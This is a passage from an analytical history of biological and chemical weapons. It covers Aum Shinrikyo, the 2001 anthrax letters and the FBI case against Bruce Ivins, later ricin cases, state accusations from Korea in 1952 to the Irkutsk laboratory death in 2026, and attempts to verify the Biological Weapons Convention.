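Aum was able to continue for five years despite these mistakes because the police did not stop it. When the Sakamoto family disappeared in 1989, relatives found an Aum badge in their flat, but the police took 16 days to visit the group, and by then Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany. Officials who took samples at Kameido in 1993 did not have them tested until after the Tokyo attack. After the Matsumoto attack, detectives concentrated on a local victim who kept weedkiller at home.

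The police had stronger evidence by the end of 1994. Neighbours of the group's compound near Mount Fuji had complained of strange smells, and soil collected beside it contained a chemical left over from making sarin. Newspapers reported the finding on 1 January 1995. But Japan had no law against making poison gas, and the police waited until fingerprints linked a member to a kidnapping. They planned their raid for 22 March, but the group attacked the underground on 20 March.

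The authorities were also cautious because Aum was legally recognised as a religious organisation, a status it had won in August 1989 by threatening lawsuits and sending members to confront officials.

Even so, the little pressure the police applied had a large effect. In October 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Fearing a search, Aum dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992. The newspaper report of January 1995 frightened the leaders into destroying most of their chemicals, which is one reason the sarin used in Tokyo was so weak.

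### Failure or warning

Aum's record supports two opposite conclusions about the danger from terrorists. Sceptics point out that the group had more money than almost any other terrorist organisation, university-trained scientists and years of near impunity, and still could not make anyone ill with a biological weapon. Bleek concludes that biological terrorism is harder than public discussion often suggests. He argues that if Aum had solved one problem, several others would probably have stopped it. The sceptical case is stronger because the police would give most groups less freedom than Aum had.

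Danzig and colleagues emphasise that Aum kept going through accidents, wasted money and repeated failure until it succeeded with sarin. They therefore think a terrorist group's early failures are no reason to relax. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have mass-produced sarin within a few years. Bleek partly shares their concern, because a more competent group might avoid many of Aum's errors.

The warning is much better supported for chemical weapons than for biological ones. In about a year, Aum's chemists went from making a few grams of sarin to a lethal attack on a city. Aum's biological work showed no comparable progress despite the group's persistence, and the botulinum attack of March 1995 was as harmless as those of 1990.

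The sceptical conclusion has limits too, because it rests on one very strange organisation. Aum also tried to cause mass death, a much harder goal than that of the Rajneeshees, who made hundreds of people ill with a common germ and did not wish to kill. Kortepeter and Parker similarly thought in 1999 that an attack by a large, well-funded group was unlikely but potentially very serious, while small groups and individuals with narrow aims were likelier to act but would do less harm.

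How close Aum came to a successful anthrax attack will probably remain uncertain. Murai was stabbed to death in April 1995, and Endo never gave the researchers his account before Japan executed him in July 2018, along with Asahara, Nakagawa, Tsuchiya and nine other members.

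## The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody in the United States killed five people by posting a handful of letters containing anthrax. Aum Shinrikyo had tried to use anthrax as a weapon but never managed to infect anyone. The bacteria in the letters belonged to a strain that American defence scientists worked with, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) eventually concluded that one of those scientists had sent the letters.

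### The letters and their victims

The first letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. One went to the *New York Post* and another to Tom Brokaw, a television newsreader at NBC. At least one more must have gone to American Media, a publisher in Florida where two employees inhaled anthrax, but nobody found it. Two further letters, postmarked 9 October, went to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. All four notes that investigators recovered were dated 11 September and ended "Allah is great".

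The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the official account of the inquiry, records that doctors mistook the first cases of skin anthrax for spider bites and other harmless complaints. Anthrax was recognised only after Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, went into hospital with what looked like pneumonia. He died on 5 October, the first of the five deaths. The last known case of inhalation anthrax in the United States had been in 1976.

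By 20 November investigators had identified 22 cases. Eleven people had inhaled the spores and eleven had the milder skin form, although four of the skin cases were only suspected (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002, *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*). All five people who died had inhaled the spores. Some accounts give 17 infections instead of 22, probably because they misread the official phrase that the letters killed five people and "sickened 17 others", which Millett and Snyder-Beattie report as 17 infections including the five deaths. The usual total of 22 leaves out a laboratory worker who caught skin anthrax in 2002 while processing samples from the investigation.

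Two of the dead had no obvious connection with the targets. Kathy Nguyen worked in a New York hospital, and nobody has established how she was exposed to the spores. Ottilie Lundgren was 94 and lived in a small town in Connecticut, and investigators believe her post had picked up spores from other mail.

### The postal workers

Daschle's staff opened the letter to him on 15 October, and doctors quickly gave antibiotics to people who had been nearby. The letter had passed through the Brentwood sorting office in Washington three days earlier, but Brentwood stayed open until 21 October. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* (Dewan, Fry and colleagues, 2002) reports that four men who worked there all fell ill on 16 October. Thomas Morris died on the day the building closed, and Joseph Curseen died the day after.

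The Postal Service had relied on public health officials, who told it that the risk was minimal. The officials did not know that enough spores could leak from a sealed envelope to kill someone working in the same building. This is the explanation in *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, said they would have acted differently if they had understood the danger.

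A late warning came from New Jersey, where two postal workers had developed sores in late September. On 18 October tests pointed to skin anthrax, and the Postal Service closed the sorting office near Trenton that day. Brentwood had handled the same letters to senators but stayed open, because the CDC recommended closing a building only if someone there had inhaled anthrax, as doctors can easily treat the skin form. Closing Brentwood on 18 October would have been too late to prevent the four infections, but it might have sent the sick men to hospital sooner.

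Many postal workers thought the government had cared more about the Senate's staff than about them. All four Brentwood patients were black. GAO reported this perception, along with an older distrust of postal managers, but did not judge whether the decisions had been right. It mainly advised officials facing an uncertain and possibly deadly risk to choose the course that would do the least harm if they turned out to be wrong.

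After Brentwood closed, officials offered antibiotics to everyone who worked there, because they could not tell who had inhaled spores. Nasal swabs from 3,110 employees and visitors were all negative. Of the 2,403 employees, 1,870 collected the main 50-day supply from the health authorities. Dewan and colleagues think the drugs prevented many more cases, which is plausible given how slowly some of the Sverdlovsk victims had fallen ill.

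### What the letters cost

Brentwood stayed closed until December 2003 and the Trenton office until March 2005. Decontaminating buildings cost about $320 million, including sampling and moving staff, according to a Canadian study summarised in CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2012). Laboratory technicians ran more than a million tests on 125,000 samples, according to Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011).

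Medical care cost about another $177 million. Zacchia and Schmitt (2018), in *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks*, found that the largest share went on people who sought preventive treatment without any sign that they had been exposed to the spores. Officials judged about 10,000 people to be at risk and put them on antibiotics.

### From the wrong suspect to the flask

At first the FBI did not know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person had sent the letters. Investigators took almost a year to find the postbox the sender had used. They swabbed 621 boxes whose mail went to the Trenton office and found heavy contamination in one, opposite the main entrance to Princeton University.

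In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked from 1997 to 1999 at the Army's Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick. He had had access to the strain in the letters, and in 2001 he had obtained several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax, which he was taking for a persistent infection. The Department of Justice later cleared him completely, because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch it came to suspect as the source. In 2008 it settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

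The genetic work took much longer. Scientists soon knew that Stevens's blood and the letters contained the same strain, called Ames. It came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. The Army institute had received the strain and shared it with other laboratories, so the finding pointed to a laboratory but did not identify which one. Standard tests could not distinguish one Ames sample from another.

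When technicians grew bacteria from the letters, some colonies looked different from the rest because they carried mutations. The FBI's contractors developed tests for four of these mutations and applied them to about a thousand samples of the Ames strain from American and foreign laboratories. Eight samples had all four, and the bureau traced all eight to a single flask at Fort Detrick, labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years, had created the batch in 1997 and kept it.

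Ivins, who had been helping the FBI as an anthrax expert, became its main suspect in 2007. He died by suicide on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to ask for permission to seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

### The case against Ivins and its critics

Prosecutors had no confession and no witness. They based their case on the flask and on ruling out everyone else who could have used it. They added that Ivins had worked alone at night in the laboratory just before each posting and could not explain why. His vaccine programme had been in trouble before the attacks and revived after them. The envelopes came from a batch on sale near his home. The Princeton postbox stood outside a building used by a sorority he had been obsessed with for forty years. He also habitually drove long distances to post parcels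 under false names.

The FBI had asked the National Academies to review its laboratory work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not properly explored that possibility. Even if the anthrax did come from the flask, someone must have grown a new batch from it. The review did not consider the police evidence or assess Ivins's guilt.

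ProPublica's *Despite Evidence of FBI Bungling, New Probe Into Anthrax Killings Unlikely* reported that Ivins had worked similar evening hours in other parts of the institute in the preceding months, which weakens the prosecutors' claim that his nights in the laboratory were unusual. Prosecutors had also accused him of trying to deceive them in April 2002 with a misleading sample from his flask, but the National Research Council found the genetic evidence on that sample weaker than prosecutors had said.

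Some scientists doubted that Ivins had the skill to make the powder. Three of them thought that chemicals in it pointed to sophisticated manufacture, according to a newspaper editorial reproduced in PBS's *NYT Calls for New Anthrax Investigation*. Other experts suspected that the chemicals were meaningless contamination. The National Research Council found no sign that anyone had added a substance to help the powder spread, and could not determine how much skill or time was needed to make it. That uncertainty weakens both the argument that Ivins could not have done it and the prosecutors' claim that he was one of very few people who could.

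The FBI's defenders reply that the critics judge each piece of evidence separately. Rachel Lieber, the lead prosecutor, told ProPublica that the science was one part of a much larger body of evidence, and that a trial has a different standard of proof from a research project. Paul Keim, the geneticist who had identified Aum's vaccine strain, tested more than 1,500 samples for the bureau. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Science in anthrax letter case comes under attack* that the review had affirmed the strength of the match. ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* does not challenge the evidence about the postbox and the sorority.

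A second official review, GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), did not end the argument. It found that the genetic tests were generally valid but that the FBI had no common framework for them, so each contractor had developed its tests differently. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to find out whether the telltale mutations could appear in other cultures, but nobody carried them out. CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) notes that the auditors took no position on Ivins's guilt, which many of his former colleagues still disputed.

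The missing experiments matter because the FBI narrowed its suspects to Ivins through the flask. If the four mutations rarely occur together, only people with access to RMR-1029 or its descendants could have made the powder, and the FBI had a short list. If the mutations easily arise together, that list was incomplete. The eight matching samples all had the same ancestor, which favours the FBI's case, since a combination that arose easily should have appeared elsewhere among a thousand samples. The reviewers also noted inconsistent traces of Ames DNA from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. No bacteria grew from the samples, and the reviewers asked for a fuller study.

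The flask is therefore the probable source and Ivins the probable sender. Because he died, no defence lawyer ever cross-examined the government's witnesses. Genetic evidence could only narrow the FBI's search to a list of people with access. Investigators of the Sverdlovsk leak, the other major case of tracing an anthrax outbreak, had to find only a building rather than a person.

### More money, more laboratories, more insiders

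Fear of another attack changed American policy quickly. By 2011 the country had put an estimated $67 billion into biosecurity since the attacks, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Decade after Amerithrax attacks, nation better prepared*. One programme, Project BioShield, had $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and drugs for a national stockpile. If Ivins sent the letters to save his vaccine work, he achieved his aim. Experts still doubted that the country could cope with a very large anthrax attack or with attacks on several cities at once.

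Congress also tightened control of the most dangerous agents. Until 2001, federal rules had mainly covered laboratories that sent such agents to one another. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 barred certain people from possessing them, required every laboratory holding them to register, and required government background checks for anyone with access. Culture collections had once supplied microbes to the public with little scrutiny, but *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes access to dangerous ones such as anthrax as "now severely restricted".

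The new money paid for many more laboratories and for training many more people to handle these agents. Critics objected that this made another insider attack more likely, and the 2001 letters support that objection. Manheim and Lewis point out that the attack was possible only because someone had access to samples in a research laboratory and had learned there how to work with anthrax. More laboratories also meant more chances of an accident. Manheim and Lewis's list for 2004 alone includes five workers exposed to anthrax at a research centre in Oakland, California, and three people infected with tularaemia at Boston University.

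Defenders of the expansion reply that nobody can develop vaccines and drugs against these diseases without handling the organisms, and that the antibiotics used in 2001 show the value of preparing. They also argue that better screening can offset the risk of giving more people access. The older screening was evidently poor. Ivins kept his access to anthrax for years, although one of his therapists stated in court papers that a previous psychiatrist had called him homicidal. In 2010 President Barack Obama ordered tighter security for the most dangerous agents, and later rules required laboratories to assess whether staff who work with them are suitable. Such checks can catch obvious warning signs but will not identify a dangerous scientist who shows none.

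### Small cases since 2001

No later biological attack in the United States has come close to the toll of the letters. Most of the cases that have reached court involve the toxin ricin. In 2013 two people separately posted letters containing ricin to President Obama, and each tried to frame somebody else. One received 25 years in prison and the other 18. In 2023 a Canadian woman received almost 22 years for sending ricin to President Donald Trump. In 2020 a German court jailed a married couple over a plan for a ricin attack in Cologne, the husband for ten years and the wife for eight. Ricin killed nobody in any of these cases.

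In January 2025 a British teenager, Axel Rudakubana, pleaded guilty to producing ricin, which he had not used, and to murdering three girls with a knife in Southport. The judge sentenced him to at least 52 years.

Another American case in 2025 looked less alarming in court than it had at the time of arrest. Federal prosecutors charged a Chinese researcher in Michigan over a fungus that attacks wheat, and called the fungus a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism. She pleaded guilty in November to smuggling and making false statements. The court sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in custody, and she had to leave the country.

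## Accusations against states, from the Korean War to 2026

The charge against the Michigan researcher shrank once prosecutors had to defend it in court. Governments that accuse each other of biological warfare rarely have to do the same. The accused state controls the sites, the accuser usually keeps its best evidence secret, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to settle the dispute. Some accusations have therefore lasted for decades after most specialists stopped believing them.

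### Korea, 1952

On 22 February 1952, with the Korean War in stalemate, North Korea's foreign minister accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China repeated the charge and said that American aircraft had also attacked its north-eastern provinces. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, denied it and asked the Red Cross to investigate. China and North Korea would not admit the Red Cross, and in July the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for a Red Cross investigation.

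Many people found the charge believable. The United States had protected Ishii from prosecution, had not ratified the Geneva Protocol and was expanding a secret weapons programme. China had also suffered real attacks with infected fleas a decade earlier. Chen Wengui, who had investigated the Changde plague in 1941, took part in the Chinese investigations of 1952.

China received an International Scientific Commission instead of the Red Cross. The commission was arranged through the Soviet-supported World Peace Council. Its best-known member was Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist and historian of Chinese science. The Soviet member, Nikolai Zhukov-Verezhnikov, had been a medical expert at the Khabarovsk trial. After a summer in China and North Korea, the six scientists concluded in a report of more than 600 pages that American forces had used bacteriological weapons. They reprinted Chen's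 account of Changde and suggested that the Americans had developed Japanese methods further.

The commission had mostly examined specimens and witnesses that its hosts supplied. Needham trusted the Chinese scientists, some of whom he knew from his years in wartime China, not to invent evidence. Entomologists elsewhere pointed out that some of the insects, such as springtails, do not carry human diseases. More than thirty captured American airmen had also signed confessions. After their release in 1953, they withdrew the confessions and said they had been isolated and threatened, though they faced possible punishment at home if they did not recant.

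The most damaging evidence against the charge appeared in January 1998, when the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published extracts from twelve Soviet documents. The historian Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg published translations and commentary later that year. Most of the documents date from the months after Stalin's death in March 1953, when Soviet officials were investigating the affair. Former advisers in North Korea told the investigators they had helped prepare false sites of infection before foreign delegations arrived. In May the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious" and recommended that China and North Korea drop them.

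The Canadian historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman disagree. In *The United States and Biological Warfare*, published the same year, they argued from Chinese and American archives that the United States had the means and the will to experiment with such weapons in Korea. Defenders of the charge also object that the Soviet documents are copies a researcher made by hand, and that nobody has produced the originals. The police chief Lavrenty Beria was using the affair against a rival at the time, so the witnesses may have told him what he wanted to hear. Weathersby answered that the papers contain too many specific, interlocking details to be easily forged. Beria's motive explains why he reopened the matter, but the rest of the leadership had no obvious reason to embarrass itself before Mao over a charge it believed.

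The American writer Jeffrey Kaye has raised a harder objection. Declassified American intelligence summaries describe intercepted messages in which Chinese and North Korean units reported germ attacks to one another, and soldiers would have had little reason to lie to their own side. But the messages show only what the soldiers believed. Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea, called the affair a false alarm in an account that a Chinese magazine published in 2013, after his death. He wrote that troops had found insects on the snow and reported them in good faith, and that his own teams had been unable to confirm an attack.

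The two kinds of evidence are consistent if frightened soldiers made an honest mistake and officials later fabricated evidence to support it. On the report's evidence scale, the charge is refuted, though the original Soviet files would make the refutation firmer. China has never withdrawn the charge.

### Yellow rain

The American accusation of 1981 began with Hmong refugees who had fought on the American side in Laos and fled to Thailand. From the late 1970s they described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people bleed, vomit and die. Similar stories came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence. A laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The State Department later attributed more than 10,000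 deaths in the three countries to attacks by the Soviet Union and its allies. If this was true, the Soviet Union had broken the Convention by supplying a toxin weapon.

Scientists who examined the yellow spots under microscopes found pollen. American officials suggested that the weapon's makers had added it to help the poison stick or enter the lungs. But the grains were mostly hollow, as pollen is after an insect has digested it, and they came from plants that grow in South-East Asia. Matthew Meselson, the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and others proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in flight in large numbers. In 1984 the team went to Thailand and was caught in such a shower from bees flying too high to be easily noticed. Chinese scientists had already attributed a similar yellow rain in Jiangsu province to bee droppings in the 1970s.

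The US Army's own chemists and laboratories in other countries tested many more samples and could not confirm the original findings of toxins. A US government team sent to Bangkok re-interviewed refugees and found that some who had described attacks had only heard about them from others.

The American government has not formally retracted the accusation, and some researchers still think it was partly right. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalysed a large body of declassified evidence, including medical records and refugees' testimony. They concluded that it strongly supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons had been used, although they could not reach a definitive judgement. Many Hmong survivors also reject the bee explanation. In 2012 Eng Yang, who had lived through the period in Laos, told the American radio programme *Radiolab* that he had seen what happened to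 his people. His niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang, accused the presenters of dismissing him.

The bee droppings explain the yellow spots but not every death. Nobody disputes that the Laotian army attacked Hmong villages, and people there also died of hunger and disease. Some may have been exposed to tear gas or another chemical. Katz and Singer's method is weak here because agreement among many accounts adds little if the witnesses had talked to one another in the same camp. No reliable physical evidence now supports the specific claim of a Soviet toxin weapon, and the use of some other chemical remains an allegation.

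### What the United States now alleges

The U.S. State Department (2025) set out its current charges against four countries in its annual arms control report to Congress, which covers 2024. The wording deliberately differs from country to country. The department published few details of its evidence and referred readers with the right clearance to classified versions.

The department uses its strongest language about Russia. It judges that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is "in violation" of Articles I and II of the Convention. It believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes. This is a much firmer charge than in 2019, when, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the department wrote only that available information "does not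 allow the United States to conclude" that Russia had met its duty under Article II to destroy or convert what it inherited. By 2021 the department was asserting an active programme, in a passage quoted in a bill in the U.S. Congress.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of that change came from new intelligence. Russia denies the charge, and the published case against it rests largely on its secrecy: the closed military institutes, a law against disclosing information about the Soviet programme, and annual declarations that repeat "nothing new to declare". This secrecy justifies suspicion, but a country could also hide an abandoned programme or a purely defensive one.

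The department describes North Korea's programme in nearly the same words, as "a dedicated, national-level offensive BW program". It believes that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, kept its programme after joining the Convention in 1987, and can alter organisms genetically. It says North Korea can "probably" deliver agents by sprayers or poison pens. North Korea denies having such weapons, and sent its only declaration in 1990, with nothing to report. In 2015, after an American analyst suggested that a pesticide institute in Pyongyang could make anthrax, North Korea mockingly invited the entire US Congress to come and look.

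The department believes that Iran "has not abandoned its intention to conduct research and development" on biological agents and toxins for offensive purposes, and that it could turn medical research to weapons if its leaders asked. But the department does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. It defines a biological warfare programme as an effort that a state's leadership has approved, so it has not shown that Iran has one. Iran has told other parties that it has no biodefence programme and has carried out only some defensive studies. Its last two declarations, for 2016 and 2021, were incomplete.

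The department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, including for some years after it joined the Convention in 1984, and says it lacks enough information to determine whether China has eliminated it. It is also concerned about Chinese military research on marine toxins, which could serve medicine or weapons. Its main finding is that China "previously engaged" in such activities, although the explanation beneath it describes work done in 2024. The department says that China could probably use public artificial intelligence tools for weapons work, but this is not evidence that China has done so. China denies ever having had an offensive programme, and since 2020 its officials have repeatedly demanded that the United States open Fort Detrick to inspection.

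In an October 2025 article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), Seth Carus and Glenn Cross, the historian of Rhodesia's poisonings, acknowledge American unease about Russia and North Korea but consider fears of a near-term biological arms race overstated. They argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead governments to start weapons programmes, and that being associated with one is politically damaging.

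### New buildings at Sergiyev Posad

Some of the evidence about Russia comes from satellite photographs. The military virus institute that the Soviet Union opened at Zagorsk, now called Sergiyev Posad, still exists. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published images of construction there that began after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Workers were renovating the old complex and had started ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of floor space. Specialists who studied the images for the newspaper thought that several of the buildings had features of laboratories for the most dangerous viruses, such as extensive air-handling equipment. The U.S. State Department reported that the renovation continued through 2024.

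Russia has said that the institute will study viruses such as Ebola to protect the country against epidemics and bioterrorism. Photographs from above cannot disprove this, because a defensive laboratory for Ebola needs the same air filters as an offensive one. At Al Hakam in Iraq, inspectors could not be sure of the building's purpose even from inside it. The images do show that Russia is investing heavily in a site with an offensive past that it has never mentioned in its declarations.

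### The Ukrainian laboratories

In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that Ukrainian laboratories funded by the United States had been developing biological weapons. Its officials spoke of diseases carried by migrating birds and of agents aimed at particular ethnic groups. The United States had begun paying to secure former Soviet weapons sites after the Soviet collapse, and it later extended the work to public health laboratories that held dangerous microbes. Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2005, and the recipients included the former anti-plague institute in Odesa.

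Some real events made the story easier to believe. Victoria Nuland, a senior American diplomat, told senators that Ukraine had "biological research facilities" and that she worried about Russian troops seizing them. The World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous samples so that shelling could not release them, and Russia presented the destruction as a cover-up. Biologists who read the strain lists Russia published said the lists described ordinary public health collections. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

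Russia then called a formal consultation under Article V of the Convention, which only Cuba had done before, in 1997. The parties met in Geneva that September and could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's members, including Russia and the United States. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

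Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, revived the dispute in 2026. She had publicly raised the danger of these laboratories in March 2022. In May 2026 she announced an investigation into American support for laboratories abroad, and on 12 June she released papers on it. According to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*, her office said the papers showed "longstanding" American funding for more than 120 laboratories where scientists study pathogens, some of them dangerous.

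A week later Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, called the papers further evidence that Ukraine had broken the Convention. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that he based this on claims that more than forty of the laboratories were in Ukraine and that a map in the release linked Ukrainian sites to work on plague, anthrax, tularaemia, Marburg fever and Ebola. His ministry also said the papers indicated that American authorities had concealed information.

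The funding is real, and it was public before the release. In June 2022 the Pentagon announced that it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites over two decades. The list of diseases does not prove that the laboratories were developing weapons. Anthrax and tularaemia occur naturally in Ukraine, so its doctors and vets must be able to recognise them. Ebola and Marburg do not occur there naturally, so those entries most need explaining, though a laboratory can study how to detect an imported disease without keeping the live virus.

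To prove a breach, Russia would need evidence of a hostile purpose or of unexplained quantities, such as the missing growth media in Iraq. Rtishchev cited nothing comparable. He gave no evidence of a production plant, a weapon or an order to make one. If American officials did withhold information, that would be a reason to question them about their spending and safety rules, but it would not show that a diagnostic laboratory was a weapons site.

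### A death in Irkutsk

In the autumn of 2026 suspicion fell on a Russian laboratory. Darya Shipilova, 28, worked at the anti-plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk. She went into hospital in the nearby town of Shelekhov on 29 September and died there during the night of 1 to 2 October. An anonymous colleague told the local outlet People of Baikal that Shipilova had fallen ill at work with what looked like a cold, without a fever, then got worse and developed swelling.

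Officials first treated the danger as serious, quarantining the hospital and isolating about 200 of her contacts. The regional governor, Igor Kobzev, cited "a particularly dangerous infection", and Russia's chief public health officer flew in the same day. The first press reports said she had caught pneumonic plague, the form that infects the lungs and can pass between people through the air. Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026), a translation of the local investigation, records that pro-government outlets soon deleted these reports. A neighbour said the first team to disinfect Shipilova's building had mentioned a "deadly virus", while a later one, in protective suits, claimed to be spraying for cockroaches.

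The authorities then denied that she had had plague. The public health agency, Rospotrebnadzor, attributed her death to "pneumonia of unknown cause". Officials also said her illness had nothing to do with her work, but it is hard to rule out a laboratory infection without knowing what the infection was.

The World Health Organization asked Russia for information on 3 October, under the international rules on reporting health emergencies. Russia replied two days later that the region had had no recent case of plague. On 7 October Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the organisation's director-general, said it still could not make a full risk assessment. It wanted to know which tests doctors had done and how officials had traced the contacts of the laboratory worker who died. ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026) quotes his colleague Maria Van Kerkhove as saying,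 "We don't know exactly how this person died." Asked about an accident at the laboratory, she said she knew only what the media had reported.

The United States sent Russia a formal diplomatic complaint and warned that Russia's silence went against its health obligations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). In *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, Young (2026) found that specialists were sceptical of the official assurances, and one recalled that the anti-plague institutes had taken part in the Soviet weapons programme.

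On 8 October Kobzev announced that the emergency measures were over. According to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026), he said that Shipilova had community-acquired pneumonia (caught outside a hospital) and that vaccination had made her immune to the dangerous infections she worked with. He also said that investigators had found no accident at the institute and that all her contacts were healthy.

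The best evidence that no outbreak followed is that her contacts stayed healthy. Pneumonic plague usually causes symptoms within a few days, so most people she had infected would have fallen ill by 8 October. This does not establish what killed her, because patients with plague do not always infect others, and antibiotics can protect people who have been exposed. Vaccination does not settle the cause either, because plague vaccines protect imperfectly. Quarantining 200 people was a sensible response to an unexplained fatal pneumonia in someone who worked with plague, whatever the cause.

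Shipilova may therefore have caught plague at work, but this is unconfirmed. Even if a test proved that she did, it would be evidence of a laboratory accident, not of a weapon, because Russia may lawfully study plague to prevent it. Preserved tissue helped to settle the Sverdlovsk case, and a laboratory outside Russia could probably determine within days what killed Shipilova if it had a sample of her tissue.

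## Attempts to verify the Convention, 1991 to 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had international inspectors, as the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons do. Nobody can oblige Russia, for example, to hand over a tissue sample from Irkutsk or to let foreigners into the institute at Sergiyev Posad. The Convention's members came closest to creating an inspectorate in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that had taken more than six years to negotiate. In December 2026 they were still trying to agree on how to reopen the subject.

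### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear and chemical inspectors rely heavily on accounting. They compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it, and ask about any shortfall. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), which the analyst Richard Guthrie published as CBW Events, explains that this works badly in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. A country can destroy its stock before an inspection and grow another from a small sample afterwards, so an empty storeroom is weak evidence of disarmament.

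The buildings are ambiguous too, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. Staff can also clean a laboratory quickly, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Drug companies worry that a visitor who takes samples could give a competitor their most valuable secret, which may be the strain they grow or the way they grow it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an organisation in The Hague with about 500 staff. Its inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended in 2023. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, only a support unit of four people in Geneva and a budget of roughly $2 million a year.

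Chemical inspection has its own failures. No member of the chemical treaty has used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and inspectors spent years finding things it had left out. But they could establish that the declaration was incomplete, because they had the staff and the authority to check it.

CBW Events notes that doubling the budget for aid projects might double the benefits, but doubling the budget for verification would not double anyone's confidence in compliance. Because more spending would not bring certainty, governments have to decide how much doubt to accept, a political question that technical studies cannot settle.

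### Declarations that nobody checks

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year as "confidence-building measures", and in 1991 they expanded the reporting forms. Governments report their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and any past weapons programmes.

For years most governments did not file reports. The number of reports first passed one hundred in 2023, when 106 states filed. There were 113 in 2024 and 117 by 9 December 2025, the sixth record year in a row, but more than seventy of the Convention's 189 members had still sent nothing that year. A delegate from Bhutan said the main obstacle was a lack of staff and money rather than of political will. That is believable for small states with few laboratories, but it does not explain why North Korea has filed nothing since 1990.

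The larger weakness is that nobody verifies the reports. The Soviet Union took part from the start but left out its weapons programme. Some governments do not publish their reports. Members also disagree about whether they must file, because the duty comes from conference decisions, not the treaty. Asking for more detail would make the reports more useful, but fewer states might file them.

The declarations still have some value. To fill in the forms, a government has to find out what its ministries and laboratories are doing, and a false entry gives other governments something specific to challenge. Russia has proposed adding military medical work on foreign territory to the declarations, which would cover American projects like those it denounced in Ukraine.

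### The expert study and the visits to Russia

The 1991 conference also asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 methods. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific journals and studying satellite pictures, while others required access to a site, such as auditing its records or interviewing its staff. The experts concluded that no single method would be enough but that some, especially in combination, would help. According to CBW Events, nobody has examined the science of verifying the Convention as thoroughly since.

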